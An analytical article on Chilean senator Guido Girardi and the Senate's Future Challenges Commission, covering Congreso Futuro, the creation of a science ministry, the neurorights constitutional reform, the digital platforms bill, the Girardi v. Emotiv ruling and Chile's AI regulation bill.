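# Guido Girardi, the Chilean Senate's Future Challenges Commission and his technology agenda

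## Founding the commission and Congreso Futuro, 2011 to 2018

Guido Girardi Lavín (born 1961) is a Chilean physician and politician of the centre-left Party for Democracy (PPD). He specialised in paediatrics and epidemiology, sat in the Chamber of Deputies from 1994 to 2006 and represented western Santiago in the Senate from 2006 to 2022. He was President of the Senate from 15 March 2011 to 20 March 2012. During his presidency he promoted the Future Challenges Commission, a Senate committee on the future, science, technology and innovation, and Congreso Futuro, a yearly public forum where scientists and thinkers speak to legislators and citizens. He continued to work on both long afterwards. The commission later sponsored bills on neurotechnology and digital platforms.

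Much of the detailed work on a Chilean bill happens in committee. Under the Senate's standing orders (Senado de Chile, *Reglamento del Senado*, 2025), a permanent committee normally has five senators, who elect their own chair. They study the bills in their field, propose changes and report to the full Senate. They may ask officials to appear, consult any specialist and hear anyone they think useful. If a committee goes two years without deciding on a bill, the bill is archived automatically, unless the Chamber of Deputies has already passed it.

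Only the President of the Republic and members of Congress can introduce bills. Under article 65 of the Constitution, at most five senators or ten deputies may sign a bill introduced by members, which is called a motion. Only the President can propose new public spending.

### Why Girardi acted in 2011

Girardi has explained his reasons mainly in retrospect. In *Our challenge is to democratize the future* (2021), an interview for the UNESCO-backed Latin American science forum CILAC, he first described his education at a French school and his later training with the French thinker Edgar Morin, whose theory of "complex thinking" is that specialised disciplines cut problems into pieces and lose the connections between them. Girardi said that when he became President of the Senate, he saw that industrial-age institutions no longer suited society.

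Girardi also argued that intellectuals and scientists had worked inside the state, the parties and the bureaucracy in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. By the twenty-first, he said, they had left for universities and civil society, so politicians had to go and find them. He told CILAC that parliamentarians were "relatively illiterate for many of the problems" before them.

Girardi's remedy was a legislative committee in which university heads, research centres and members of the Chilean Academy of Sciences would take part alongside senators. He wrote that the idea took shape in 2011 with the Academy and a group of universities, in his introduction to the commission's record of its work, the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022).

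Both accounts date from a decade later, when Girardi had a record to defend. Part of the reasoning does appear in the programme of the first forum, Senado de Chile's *Congreso del Futuro* (2011), whose opening text warns of a "divorce" between science and citizens and between science and politics. The programme does not include the claim that experts had deserted the state, and Girardi gave no figures for that claim in either later account.

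### What kind of body it was

Some accounts date the commission to 2011, when Girardi and his allies launched the idea, and others to 2012. Its entry in the list of permanent committees dates from an amendment that the Senate approved on 14 March 2012, six days before his presidency ended. The commission therefore rests on the Senate's internal rules, not on a law. The Senate amended the entry again on 2 September 2015. The words "science, technology and innovation" in the commission's full name may date from that change, because two forum programmes, Senado de Chile's *II Congreso del Futuro* (2013) and Senado de Chile's *III Congreso del Futuro* (2014), use only the short name Comisión Desafíos del Futuro.

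Ximena Rincón, who was president of the Senate when the commission's book went to press, wrote in the book's prologue that the commission's founders were Carlos Cantero, Jovino Novoa, Francisco Chahuán, Girardi and herself. They came from both sides of Chilean politics. Fulvio Rossi was a member by January 2014, and in the 2018 to 2022 period Carolina Goic, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso de Urresti served with Girardi and Chahuán. Girardi was chair by January 2013 and was still chair in September 2014. He also appears as chair for the 2018 to 2022 period, at the end of which he left the Senate. It is less clear whether he chaired the commission without a break in between.

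The academics who take part in the commission cannot present bills, although they are usually described as able to. Neither the Constitution nor the standing orders allow it. Only the President and members of Congress can introduce a bill. Rectors cannot be members of a Senate committee either, and even a senator from outside the committee may only speak and propose amendments there, without a vote. CILAC nevertheless reported that rectors and Academy members sit at the same table as the parliamentarians and that any of them can present bills. Girardi went further in his 2022 introduction and wrote that the commission has to process the bills they present.

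The book Girardi edited lists five members of the commission, all senators. It lists more than thirty rectors separately, as members of the advisory council of the foundation that runs Congreso Futuro. In the chapter on working methods, Felipe Rivera, an adviser at the Library of Congress, wrote that scientists can speak in the commission's debates but have no binding vote. The book also presents three bills that came out of groups of experts. Senators introduced all three as motions, each with five senators' names on it, the constitutional maximum.

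So an academic could draft a text and persuade a senator to sign it. Perhaps Girardi meant that he and his colleagues had promised to sponsor such drafts. That would be a political commitment, and it would not bind anyone who joined the commission later. He also wrote of an agreement that lets the academics give their opinions in any other Senate committee. This is easier to reconcile with the rules, since every committee may already hear whomever it wants.

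The Future Challenges Commission could have considerable influence without a vote, and Rivera's chapter gives some idea of how. Most committees spend their time on government bills, often against a deadline, but this one mostly chose its own subjects. Somebody in its network (a researcher, a company, a civil society group, a speaker at Congreso Futuro) would bring a development to its attention. The senators then had to judge how deep the effects might go, on a scale from "uncertainty" to "structural change", where Rivera placed the climate crisis and artificial intelligence. They also had to judge whether the effects would arrive within one electoral cycle or over twenty years and more.

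If the senators took the subject up, they called in experts, divided the work among smaller groups and agreed on an aim. Scientists described the phenomenon while lawyers and policy specialists worked out what rules might fit it. The result could be a bill, a plan for the government to adopt or a study of possible futures. Rivera presented these steps as flexible, and the account comes from inside the institution, so it is better evidence of how the commission meant to work than of how well it worked. It does show that outsiders had the most influence in choosing the subject and defining the problem, before there was any text to vote on.

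Finland has had a parliamentary committee on the future since 1993, and the Chilean Senate replicated it in 2012, according to the foresight scholar Paola Aceituno in *Gobernanza anticipatoria y prospectiva* (2023). Finland's Committee for the Future consists of members of parliament, while academics also took part in the Chilean commission, which Girardi has called unique in the world. The Finnish committee's central task is to respond to a report on the future that each government submits, and it seldom handles bills. The Chilean commission could handle bills from the start but had no government report to respond to, so nothing obliged the Executive to discuss the long term with it.

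Aceituno also judged that until 2022 the commission had concentrated on publicising advances in science and technology, chiefly through Congreso Futuro, and had done less to build foresight into the state. Foresight here means systematically studying several possible futures to guide present decisions. Aceituno later helped lead an attempt to redirect the commission, so she had a reason to draw the contrast sharply. But the forum was certainly the commission's most visible activity in its early years.

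### The first forums

The first Congreso Futuro ran from 30 November to 3 December 2011, as part of the celebrations for the Chilean Congress's bicentenary. Girardi has described the forum as growing out of the commission, and the ideas may have developed in that order, but the first edition took place more than three months before the Senate changed its rules to establish the permanent commission. Girardi opened the event with Patricio Melero, President of the Chamber of Deputies and a member of the conservative Independent Democratic Union (UDI). The two also headed the organising committee, whose fifteen other members were mostly scientists and academics, with a few people from business and government.

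The programme had eight sessions over two days in the former Congress building in Santiago, usually with two speakers and a Chilean moderator. The organisers grouped them under four themes: extending the limits of life, whether the planet will survive, the co-evolution of humans and machines, and ideas for governing science and human coexistence. Two Nobel laureates spoke, the physicist Carlo Rubbia and the chemist Yuan Tseh Lee. Artificial intelligence was already on the agenda, with a session on neuroscience and AI by Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist at Israel's Weizmann Institute. César Hidalgo of MIT and Yuji Inoue of Toyota's information technology centre discussed digital society.

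Girardi and Melero joined the last session, on whether a knowledge society means government by "technoscience". The organisers set aside three hours on the Saturday morning for an open dialogue with the public. The programme also included an art exhibition, a concert, short films by the documentary maker Patricio Guzmán and a public evening of stargazing.

Congreso Futuro was not held in 2012. The second edition took place on 17 to 19 January 2013, and January became the usual month. By then the commission's name was on the cover, beside the name of the "Consejo del Futuro", a technical office that the commission supervised. The president of the Academy of Sciences opened the event with Girardi and the heads of both chambers. Former President Ricardo Lagos and Josep Borrell, a former president of the European Parliament, discussed citizenship and global governance, and the astrophysicist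 Brian Schmidt, a 2011 Nobel laureate, spoke about the universe.

The third edition, in January 2014, shifted its focus to Chile under the title "Mirando a Chile" (Looking at Chile). Most of its speakers worked in Chile, on subjects such as astronomy, earthquakes, water in the Coquimbo mountains and the archaeology of the Atacama desert. Senators and deputies introduced many of the sessions. The format was closer to a lecture series with politicians present than to a legislative hearing, and the programmes included no time for drafting or voting.

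The audience grew, but the published totals measure different things. Press reports put the January 2019 edition at about 45,000 people attending and a million watching online. CILAC wrote in 2021 that nearly 3,000,000 people had "attended" over ten years. That total makes sense only if it includes online viewers, since ten editions the size of 2019's would have drawn 450,000 people in person. It may also count the same person many times. The 2019 figures are more useful because they separate the two audiences. If they are right, more than twenty people watched online for each person who attended.

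### Britain and the science ministry

The commission also looked abroad for models of scientific advice. Girardi travelled to London as its chair and signed a letter of cooperation with the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the main source of scientific advice to British legislators. Adam Afriyie, the MP who chaired POST, signed for the office. The letter provided for exchanges on science and innovation, joint workshops and seminars, and exchange visits by scientists. The two institutions also planned to share experience in producing reports on how science affects public policy. A separate memorandum with the Foreign Office covered the promotion of science in Chile, especially among young people. Girardi's press office issued the announcement on the day of the signing, and Mediabanco, a Chilean press site, carried it. The announcement is good evidence of what the parties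 intended, but it doesn't show whether they carried out these plans.

The campaign for a science ministry is better documented. Its supporters thought that Chile's institutions for science had fallen behind the country's development. The third Congreso Futuro, in January 2014, closed with a round table on new institutions for science. Ricardo Solari, a former labour minister, was among the speakers. He had sat on a 2013 presidential commission that proposed a ministry, so the idea was already circulating at the highest level of government before the senators held their debate.

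On 30 September 2014 Girardi opened a seminar on Chile's scientific institutions with the rectors of the country's two most prominent universities, according to the programme in Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *Seminario Institucionalidad Científica* (2014). The commentators formed a broad coalition, which is useful to a cause with few votes of its own. They included prize-winning scientists, an army general in charge of research, and Bárbara Figueroa, the head of the main trade union federation.

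The government took the next steps. President Michelle Bachelet's advisory commission, Ciencia para el Desarrollo de Chile, worked for four months and delivered 26 proposals. In January 2017 Bachelet signed the ministry bill, which provided for a research and development agency, a permanent national council and a committee of ministers. The Universidad de Chile's account of the ceremony, which Mediabanco reprinted, traces the bill to a long discussion among many participants and gives prominence to the presidential commission, but does not mention the Senate's. Several members of Bachelet's commission, among them Juan Asenjo and Jorge Babul, had also spoken at Congreso Futuro, so the two efforts drew on the same small scientific community and their influence is hard to separate.

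Girardi later wrote that the Future Challenges Commission had promoted the law and helped draft and pass it, after many meetings with Bachelet and her successor, Sebastián Piñera. This is partly plausible. At the signing, two members of the presidential commission, Andrés Couve and María Cecilia Hidalgo, complained that the bill largely left out innovation, against their advice. The ministry Chile created in 2018 has innovation in its name, so the proposal changed at some point, and the Senate had an opportunity to help change it. But the claim that Girardi's commission did so rests on his own account. The Senate commission can fairly take credit for giving the scientists a regular platform and keeping the subject before politicians of several parties. The proposal had come from a presidential commission, and only a president could send the bill to Congress because a new ministry costs money.

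## Bills on neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms, 2019 to 2022

### The proposal for an AI strategy

In March 2019 the Future Challenges Commission set up a working group on artificial intelligence. José Rodríguez, a professor at Universidad Andrés Bello and winner of a national prize for applied science, coordinated it. The other eleven members were mostly computer scientists and engineers, but included a neuroscientist, Pedro Maldonado, and a philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig. Staff from the Senate and the Library of Congress helped with the research. The group's work led to Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), which the commission presented to President Sebastián Piñera in September. About a hundred experts contributed to it over seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from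 AC3E, an engineering research centre with three researchers in the group.

The document was not itself a strategy. It made the case for having one and set out a plan for writing it. The group had looked at the strategies of eight other countries, and it found that Chile had few AI researchers and no general programme for teaching the subject in schools. It also described six risks:

- AI could replace workers.
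- It could take over decisions that people might make for themselves.
- It could repeat the biases in its data.
- Its need for data conflicted with privacy.
- People might not be able to understand how it worked.
- It could widen the gap between the many who produce data and the few who control it.

The group wanted a formal government body to run the project, starting with a six-week national consultation online. AI would help analyse the answers. Specialists would then study the gaps and opportunities and propose key actions with an estimated budget. The copper workers' federation took part in one of the group's open meetings, which was about work. The participants recommended a survey of Chilean employment to find out which jobs were likely to disappear.

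In El Mercurio's *Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial* (2019), Girardi argued that Chile would not develop unless it became a leader in AI. He said Congress was debating a 40-hour working week as if it were still the twentieth century, when the real problem was automation.

The science ministry began working on AI policy before the commission delivered its document on AI in September 2019. In the first half of that year, it worked with two other ministries to compare foreign strategies and found more than 30 AI projects under way in Chilean public services, according to the decree that approved the policy, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). Piñera ordered a national strategy in August 2019, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). Girardi told the Senate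 in December 2020 that the government had taken up the commission's work on AI.

The commission contributed most clearly through two of the academics who had led the drafting for the senators and then joined the committee of experts the ministry was assembling that September. The process that followed also looked much like the one they had proposed. A ministry ran it, more than 8,000 people took part in meetings and online seminars, and 209 people and organisations commented on a draft. But the decree does not credit the commission with that design, and a ministry could easily have thought of consulting the public by itself. The decree describes the commission as having "complemented" the ministries' diagnosis, which seems about right. A later official text on AI policy, in Diario Oficial (2025), describes the commission as backing the 2019 diagnosis.

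### Yuste's warning and the constitutional reform

The commission had much more control over its next project. Rafael Yuste is a Spanish neurobiologist at Columbia University who helped launch the BRAIN Initiative, a large American programme of brain research. He spoke at Congreso Futuro three times and, according to Girardi, warned about neurotechnology on his second visit. Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering led the Morningside Group, 25 researchers who had argued in the journal *Nature* in 2017 that devices connecting brains to computers required new protections. The group's proposals became known as neurorights.

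Yuste told the commission that devices that take information out of the brain threaten mental privacy, and that devices that put information in could change what a person thinks or wants. He said the second kind could also give some people mental abilities that others cannot afford. Girardi thought legislators had waited too long to regulate digital platforms, and that the companies were by then very hard to control. He argued that legislators could regulate neurotechnology before the products went on sale.

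On 7 October 2020 Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso de Urresti introduced two motions. Boletín 13.827-19 (a boletín number identifies a bill in Congress) was a constitutional reform. Boletín 13.828-19 was an ordinary bill with the detailed rules. On the Senate floor Girardi named five protections that the senators were seeking:

1. Mental privacy.
2. Personal identity and autonomy.
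3. Free will and self-determination.
4. Fair access to technology that increases mental ability.
5. Protection against bias in algorithms and automated decisions.

Under the first version of the constitutional reform, no authority or individual could use technology to "increase, diminish or disturb" a person's integrity without proper consent, and only a law could limit this right. The sponsors placed the text in article 19 no. 1 of the Constitution, which protects life and physical and psychic integrity. People can defend these rights through a protection action, a fast court procedure that Girardi later used against Emotiv, a maker of brain-reading headsets.

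The commission approved the reform in general by 5 to 0, and the full Senate followed on 16 December 2020 with 37 votes in favour, eight more than it needed. Agreeing on the wording took longer, as Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) shows. Piñera proposed a general principle that science and technology should serve people, with no mention of the brain. Girardi wanted a right to "cerebral inviolability", which would require both a legal basis and the person's consent to access, record or alter their neural activity. Coloma's amendment focused on medical interventions.

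Advisers to the government and the senators combined the three. The commission approved their text 3 to 0 on 12 April 2021, and the Senate passed it on 21 April. The Chamber of Deputies also approved the reform, which became law in October 2021.

Under the clause now in article 19 no. 1, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and their physical and psychic integrity. A law must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and it must give special protection to brain activity and the information from it. The commission's text had been weaker, requiring the law only to "tend" towards such protection.

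The clause names none of the five protections. It also drops Girardi's direct ban on reading or altering brain activity without consent, and leaves the rules on consent to a later law. Yuste told the commission that the plan was for the idea of psychic integrity to sum up privacy, freedom, consent and identity, and for legislation to work out the details. The second bill was therefore essential, but Congress had not finished with it when Girardi left the Senate.

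### Treating neural data like an organ

The second bill (13.828-19) defined neural data as information obtained, directly or indirectly, from the activity patterns of neurons. It prohibited intrusion into neural connections. It required consent forms to describe a device's possible effects on the body, thought and emotion. It also required the state to promote beneficial research and fair access to its results.

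The bill would have given neural data a status equivalent to that of an organ. Yuste explained that in 2020, only consumer protection law would have covered the sale of a headset that reads brain signals, and the buyer could have agreed to everything with one click. The bill would have applied medical rules instead, requiring the company to obtain free and informed consent, as a surgeon does before a transplant, and to protect the data as strictly as a patient's. Girardi also wanted criminal penalties for misuse, like those for organ trafficking.

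Yuste extended the comparison to mental enhancement. He thought medical panels could decide who would receive technology that improves memory or reasoning, just as doctors give scarce organs to the patients who need them most rather than to the highest bidder.

Comparing brain data to organs shows how serious consent should be, but the comparison is less helpful once someone has the data. A donor gives a kidney once, to one recipient, while a company can copy a recording of brain activity and analyse it again years later with better software. Rules on storage, copying and later use therefore matter more for data than for organs, and transplant law was not written to cover these.

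### Objections to neurorights

Some of the best criticism came from the project's supporters. Senator Francisco Huenchumilla pointed out that the Constitution already protected psychic integrity, and that courts in the United States and Colombia adapt old rights to new circumstances by interpreting them. He voted for the reform but urged the commission to hear from specialists in constitutional law, since the lawyer it had invited was a litigator. José Miguel Insulza first abstained, then voted in favour, though he shared Huenchumilla's doubts. Eduardo Aldunate, a professor of constitutional law, attended the next round of hearings.

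Paulina Ramos, a lawyer at the Universidad Católica's bioethics centre, asked why the reform was not in article 19 no. 4, which covers privacy and personal data. Ciro Colombara, the litigator, replied that reading a person's thoughts violates privacy, but making someone think or desire something goes further, because it takes away the ability to decide. This is a good reason for choosing no. 1 over no. 4, but it doesn't really answer Huenchumilla, because the psychic integrity already protected in no. 1 could plausibly cover that harm. The reform added an explicit reference to brain activity and brain data, so that a judge would not have to infer the protection from a general phrase.

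The second criticism was that the terms were vague. María Teresa Muñoz of the Universidad Católica del Maule noted that the first version seemed to let people consent to having their integrity "disturbed". She also asked what would happen to people with intellectual disabilities who could not give valid consent. The final clause dropped the entire rule in which the word "disturb" appeared.

Maldonado, who had worked on the AI proposal, found similar problems in the detailed bill. Some scanners measure blood flow in the brain, not the firing of neurons, so a company might get around the definition of neural data. He also thought that scientists don't yet know enough about the nervous system to list every possible emotional effect of a device, and that requiring such a list could hold back research. Eduardo Hebel, rector of the Universidad de La Frontera, reported that Chile's law on patients'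 rights had already driven some clinical trials abroad.

The philosopher Abel Wajnerman asked whether mental privacy is absolute, which the bill left open. If brain data are like other personal information, a judge might order a suspect to undergo a brain-based lie test, but if they are more like testimony, the right not to incriminate oneself might rule this out completely. Yuste's general answer to the commission was to rely on medical regulation, which works reasonably well for implants and headsets but does little to address police questioning or employers who want to monitor workers' attention.

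A harsher criticism, for which there is some evidence, is that the reform served politics more than legal protection. Senators spoke often about being first in the world, and Iván Moreira said he wanted to be "part of that history". The film director Werner Herzog, who was making a documentary on the subject, attended one of the commission's sessions. In October 2020 Chileans had voted to replace the Constitution the senators were amending, but they later rejected both proposed replacements, so the clause survived.

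The danger was also less immediate than Girardi made it sound. He told the Senate that Elon Musk's company Neuralink had built an interface that passed thoughts from one brain to another. But the motion he had signed described a wireless device that recorded a pig's neural activity as the animal moved around its pen. Yuste himself told the commission that no worrying product was yet on sale.

Still, the sponsors argued that a country should set limits before an industry grows up around a technology, and they never claimed to be responding to harm that had already occurred. The lack of dangerous products in 2020 is to be expected if they were early. The criticism is stronger when applied to the result, because a constitutional principle brings publicity as soon as it passes, but most of the practical protection was in the bill that Congress had not finished.

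### The platforms bill

On 1 September 2021 the same five senators introduced a bill to regulate digital platforms, boletín 14.561-19. Girardi had told the commission during the neurorights debate that such a bill was coming. He saw the subjects as closely related, since platforms also collect data about people to predict and influence what they do.

Three legal academics, Carlos Amunátegui, Nathalie Walker Silva and Isabel Cornejo Plaza, helped draft the digital platforms bill. Amunátegui (2021) argued in *Proyecto de ley sobre plataformas digitales* that platforms had become the arbiters of digital life, able to silence people and radicalise opinion while operating outside any regulation. The drafters wanted to bring the rule of law to the internet, and their first principle was that people should have at least the same rights online as offline.

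*Boletín N° 14.561-19*, a bill by Girardi, Goic and colleagues, would apply to any digital infrastructure that uses algorithms and people to run a space where others exchange information, goods or services, as long as it directs its content specifically at Chile (articles 2 and 3). The senators gave Facebook and Amazon as examples, but the law could also cover a small marketplace for used bicycles. Although they cited the European Commission's proposal for a Digital Services Act, which kept the heaviest duties for the largest platforms, their bill had no size threshold.

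Amunátegui found Article 13 most interesting. Because almost nobody reads a platform's terms, the article would bind consumers only to the essential and most obvious ones. The other terms would bind only the platform, unless the consumer chose to rely on them. Article 14 would require platforms to get a consumer's express, specific and informed acceptance before storing, processing or passing on their data, or tracking their location.

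Article 6 would let a platform remove a consumer's post only if the post was insulting or slanderous under civil law, contained a threat, amounted to a crime or incited one. The platform could attach a correction to clearly false information.

**Users' rights.** Users could ask a platform to explain its decisions about them, and the platform would have to hear from the user before making a final decision (articles 10 and 12). Users could always appeal to the ordinary courts. Platforms that carry news would have to offer a chronological feed, and consumers would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI. Other articles covered the correction of harmful content, age checks for adult material and the accounts of people who have died.

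**Liability.** Article 15 would make platforms strictly liable for all damage they cause to users, so users would not have to prove fault. If a platform violated the rights in the law, a judge could award up to double the damages. If the violations were systematic, the judge could also block the platform temporarily.

Suppose a woman in Valparaíso posts a video falsely claiming that a herbal tea cures pneumonia, and a moderator wants to delete it because the platform bans medical misinformation. The ban is in the platform's long terms of service, and under article 13 it probably does not bind her. Even if it did, article 6 does not allow the platform to remove the video, because it isn't an insult, a threat or, we assume, a crime. The moderator can add a notice that the tea does not cure pneumonia. If the platform deletes the video, the woman can sue, and a judge could double her damages.

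Suppose the video stays up and a viewer drinks the tea instead of going to hospital. Under article 6, the platform is not responsible for content it did not create, unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. But under article 15, it is responsible for all damage to users, whether or not it was at fault. A court might decide that the woman caused the harm rather than the platform. The bill has no rule for which article takes precedence, and a cautious company would have to worry about being sued whether it deleted the video or kept it.

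If she had falsely accused a named neighbour of theft, the platform could remove the post as slander, but a moderator would have to decide whether it was slander before any court did. Article 12 would require the platform to hear her before making its final decision, while article 6 would require it to act diligently once it knew the post was illegal. The platform could perhaps hide the post in the meantime, but the bill has no rule on temporary measures.

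The bill drew objections from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, from the University of Chile's law centre and from the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The Supreme Court reported on the bill in April 2022. The Constitution requires Congress to consult the court on bills that affect judges' powers, and this one would have given judges a new power to block platforms.

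Parts of the bill are hard to defend on the text alone. The list in article 6 does not include spam, legal pornography or off-topic posts, so the moderators of a forum for young chess players could not remove them. Article 5 would require platforms to be neutral towards content, yet article 8 would require them to protect vulnerable people from some of it. The free speech right in article 6 covers only consumers, defined as individuals who are end users, so a newspaper with an account could demand reasons for a deletion but could not use that right to prevent it.

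The bill addresses a real problem. A few companies decide what millions of people can say in public, often without giving reasons, and the rights to an explanation and an appeal would have helped. Those rights could also work without the strict limits on removal or the broad liability. The bill's main weakness is that it tries to protect people from both censorship and harmful content without explaining how a platform should choose between these aims.

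### How the two campaigns worked

The neurorights and platform bills had the same five sponsors, from five parties. Girardi (PPD), Goic (Christian Democrat) and De Urresti (Socialist) were on the centre-left, and Chahuán (National Renewal) and Coloma (UDI) were on the right. This range of parties helps explain why the constitutional reform passed so easily despite needing two-thirds of the senators in office. But the five sponsors were also the members of the commission responsible for examining the reform. When the commission approved it by 5 to 0, four of the votes came from sponsors and the fifth came from Juan Pablo Letelier, who sat in De Urresti's place.

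Academics did much of the drafting in both cases. Girardi once told the Senate that the Morningside Group had written the whole constitutional reform. Yuste gave more of the credit to a team at the Universidad Católica, working with scientists from abroad. Amunátegui, from the same university, also attended the hearings on the reform. This gave the senators expertise they lacked. Outside specialists such as Maldonado and Muñoz found faults in the neurorights texts.

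In both campaigns the sponsors also started with principles that senators from the UDI to the Socialists could agree on, such as that technology should serve people or that rights should be the same online and offline. They left for later the details that are much harder to agree on, such as whether police may scan a suspect's brain or who is liable when a false cure stays online.

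## Leaving the Senate in 2022, and the commission without him

Girardi had held his Senate seat since 2006, and his second eight-year term ended on 11 March 2022. He could not run for a third in a row because a constitutional reform limits senators to two consecutive terms (Diario Oficial, *Reforma constitucional para limitar la reelección de las autoridades que indica*, 2020).

The reform caused some confusion because it has no exemption for terms already served. The sponsors of an October 2020 bill, published by Diario Constitucional (2020), explained that constitutional rules take effect at once, so the limit applied from the next election and counted terms won in all earlier ones. El Sur's *Ley que limita reelección afecta a siete parlamentarios locales* (2020) reported that the limit affected seven members of Congress from one part of the country alone. El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Los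 aprontes para suceder a los diputados de U. Constituyente* (2021) noted that the vote of 21 November 2021 was among the first under the new rule. The limit would have kept Girardi from continuing as a senator whether or not he wanted to.

Some of his allies had helped bring this about. Congress built the reform out of six older motions. The deputies who proposed them included Chahuán, De Urresti, Goic and Rossi, who all later sat with Girardi on the Future Challenges Commission.

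The limit applies to each post separately, so Girardi could still have run for the Chamber of Deputies. Instead he kept working on Congreso Futuro through Fundación Encuentros del Futuro, the foundation that runs it.

### The commission's next project

After Girardi left, the commission changed its chair about once a year. Chahuán chaired it in 2022 and still did in January 2023, when Marca Chile (2023) listed him among the speakers at a Congreso Futuro event. Rincón followed in 2023 and Coloma in 2024. It is less clear who chaired it in 2025. By early November 2026 the chair was Rojo Edwards, a right-wing senator who was not one of its founders.

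The first three had worked with Girardi for years, as founders of the commission or sponsors of its bills. The commission's record from 2022 to 2024 therefore shows how it did without Girardi while his longtime colleagues were still involved.

The commission's main project in those years was anticipatory governance, which means making the study of possible futures part of how a state makes decisions. In June 2022 Chahuán asked the Library of Congress to study France Stratégie, a French government body that does this work, according to the commission's *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024). The commission then set up a working group under Sergio Bitar, a former minister with long experience in foresight. Aceituno, who had criticised the commission for concentrating on publicity, helped lead the specialised subgroups.

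The group heard all four living former presidents of Chile (Frei, Lagos, Piñera and Bachelet), along with former ministers, military officers, business leaders and officials from Finland, Spain and the European Union. Girardi was one of fifteen other Chilean speakers, but other people chose the subject and ran the work.

In their prologue to the book, Rincón and Coloma conceded that the commission's debates were necessary but not enough. They wanted a permanent technical body that could act quickly. Five senators, including Chahuán and Órdenes, proposed one in a constitutional reform bill (*Proyecto de reforma constitucional*, boletín 16.061-07). The reform would create a Strategic Future Agency (Agencia de Futuro Estratégico) to study global trends, describe likely scenarios and recommend strategies to the President and other authorities.

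A council of seven would run the agency. The President would appoint its members to nine-year terms with the Senate's agreement and could not remove them. The terms would be staggered, and if they were spread evenly, a president serving four years would normally fill about three seats, less than a majority.

The agency would report to both chambers of Congress every March and to the Finance Ministry before each budget debate. Every four years it would publish a document to help parties write their programmes for government.

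This would partly correct the weakness that separated the Chilean commission from the Finnish one, because senators would finally have a regular report to discuss. But the report would come from an independent agency, not from the government as in Finland. Under the proposal, the agency could make recommendations, comment on delays and suggest corrections, but it could not make a minister answer, so a president could ignore inconvenient reports.

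An agency with a council, staff and regional offices would also be expensive, and senators cannot propose new spending. They may have chosen a constitutional reform partly to get around this limit, although they said it was to protect the agency's independence. Even so, the agency would need a government willing to fund it. In June 2024 the commission's book still presented it as a proposal.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

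Girardi tested the new constitutional clause on brain activity himself. In 2022, by then a former senator, he bought an Insight, a wireless headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. He had to open an account and accept the company's terms to use it, a situation much like the one Yuste had described to the commission in 2020. Emotiv stored the recordings on its servers, and Girardi could not export them with the free licence.

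He brought a protection action against Emotiv, arguing that it did not protect users' brain data properly and had exposed him to risks such as hacking and unauthorized reuse of his data. He also objected that the company kept data for research after users closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had expressly agreed to its terms, that it did not sell the Insight as a medical device, and that anonymized data were no longer personal.

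The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the action on 24 May 2023. Girardi appealed, and on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision (rol 105.065-2023). It found violations of article 19 no. 1, which includes the new clause on brain activity, and of no. 4, on privacy.

Chilean law requires people to agree expressly to take part in scientific research, and the court held that a company cannot infer this agreement from someone's purchase and use of its product. Anonymizing the data was not enough, because the user still had not agreed to the research.

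Brain activity used to be recorded only in medical settings, so the court also thought the competent authority should examine a device like the headset before anyone sells or uses it in Chile.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of its Insight headset. It did not ban the device, but it told the health and customs authorities to assess whether its sale and data handling complied with the law.

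The judgment has attracted attention abroad as an early ruling on neural data, but scholars disagree about how far it reaches. A protection action settles a dispute between the parties, so the order required Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings but did not cover those of other users. They would have to ask the company themselves, bring their own actions or wait for the authorities to finish their review.

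How much the 2021 reform contributed is also debatable. The court relied on the new clause, but also on privacy and the older rules about research, which might have been enough on their own for Girardi to win. That would support Huenchumilla's doubts about the need for a reform.

Isabel Cornejo Plaza, who helped draft the platforms bill, took the opposing view in a 2024 article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, written with Roberto Cippitani and Vincenzo Pasquino. They argued that ordinary data protection law does not fit neural data, which can reveal intimate details about a person and may not always count as personal data. They concluded that neurorights must go further than that law.

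Both sides could be right about different cases. Privacy law worked reasonably well in the Emotiv case because the company had a named customer with an account. The court did not have to decide a case about a device that changes how someone feels without recording anything. Privacy law would work less well there, and the clause on integrity would matter more.

The reform at least gave the judges an explicit reference to brain activity to work from. But the demand for review before sale came from a court ruling in one man's lawsuit, although the second neurorights bill was supposed to settle such matters for everyone.

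In June 2024, Rincón and Coloma wrote that Congress was still discussing that bill (13.828-19), more than three and a half years after its introduction. They also cited neurorights as a clear example of the commission turning a future problem into policy, which is true of the constitutional reform but not yet of the detailed rules.

Girardi's absence is one possible explanation for the delay, but old motions often wait for years in Chile. Senado de Chile's *Nómina de proyectos en estado de tabla* (2026), a list of bills ready for debate on the Senate floor in August 2026, includes three of his motions on health. One of them, on clinical trials of medicines, has the file number right after the neurorights bill's. All three had passed committee and were still waiting more than four years after he left.

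### The AI bill and the new Congress

The commission's largest task since 2022 has been a bill to regulate artificial intelligence, boletín 16.821-19, which President Gabriel Boric's government introduced in 2024. The bill went first to the Chamber of Deputies and then to the Senate, where the Future Challenges Commission took it up.

The bill follows the European Union's AI law in sorting systems by the harm they could do, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) explained. The four levels are unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. The bill would ban systems at the unacceptable level, which include social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places.

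Companies would have heavier duties for systems used in education, employment, health and public order. A supervisory body could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (a Chilean tax unit), or about 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.4 million) at the unit's December 2026 value.

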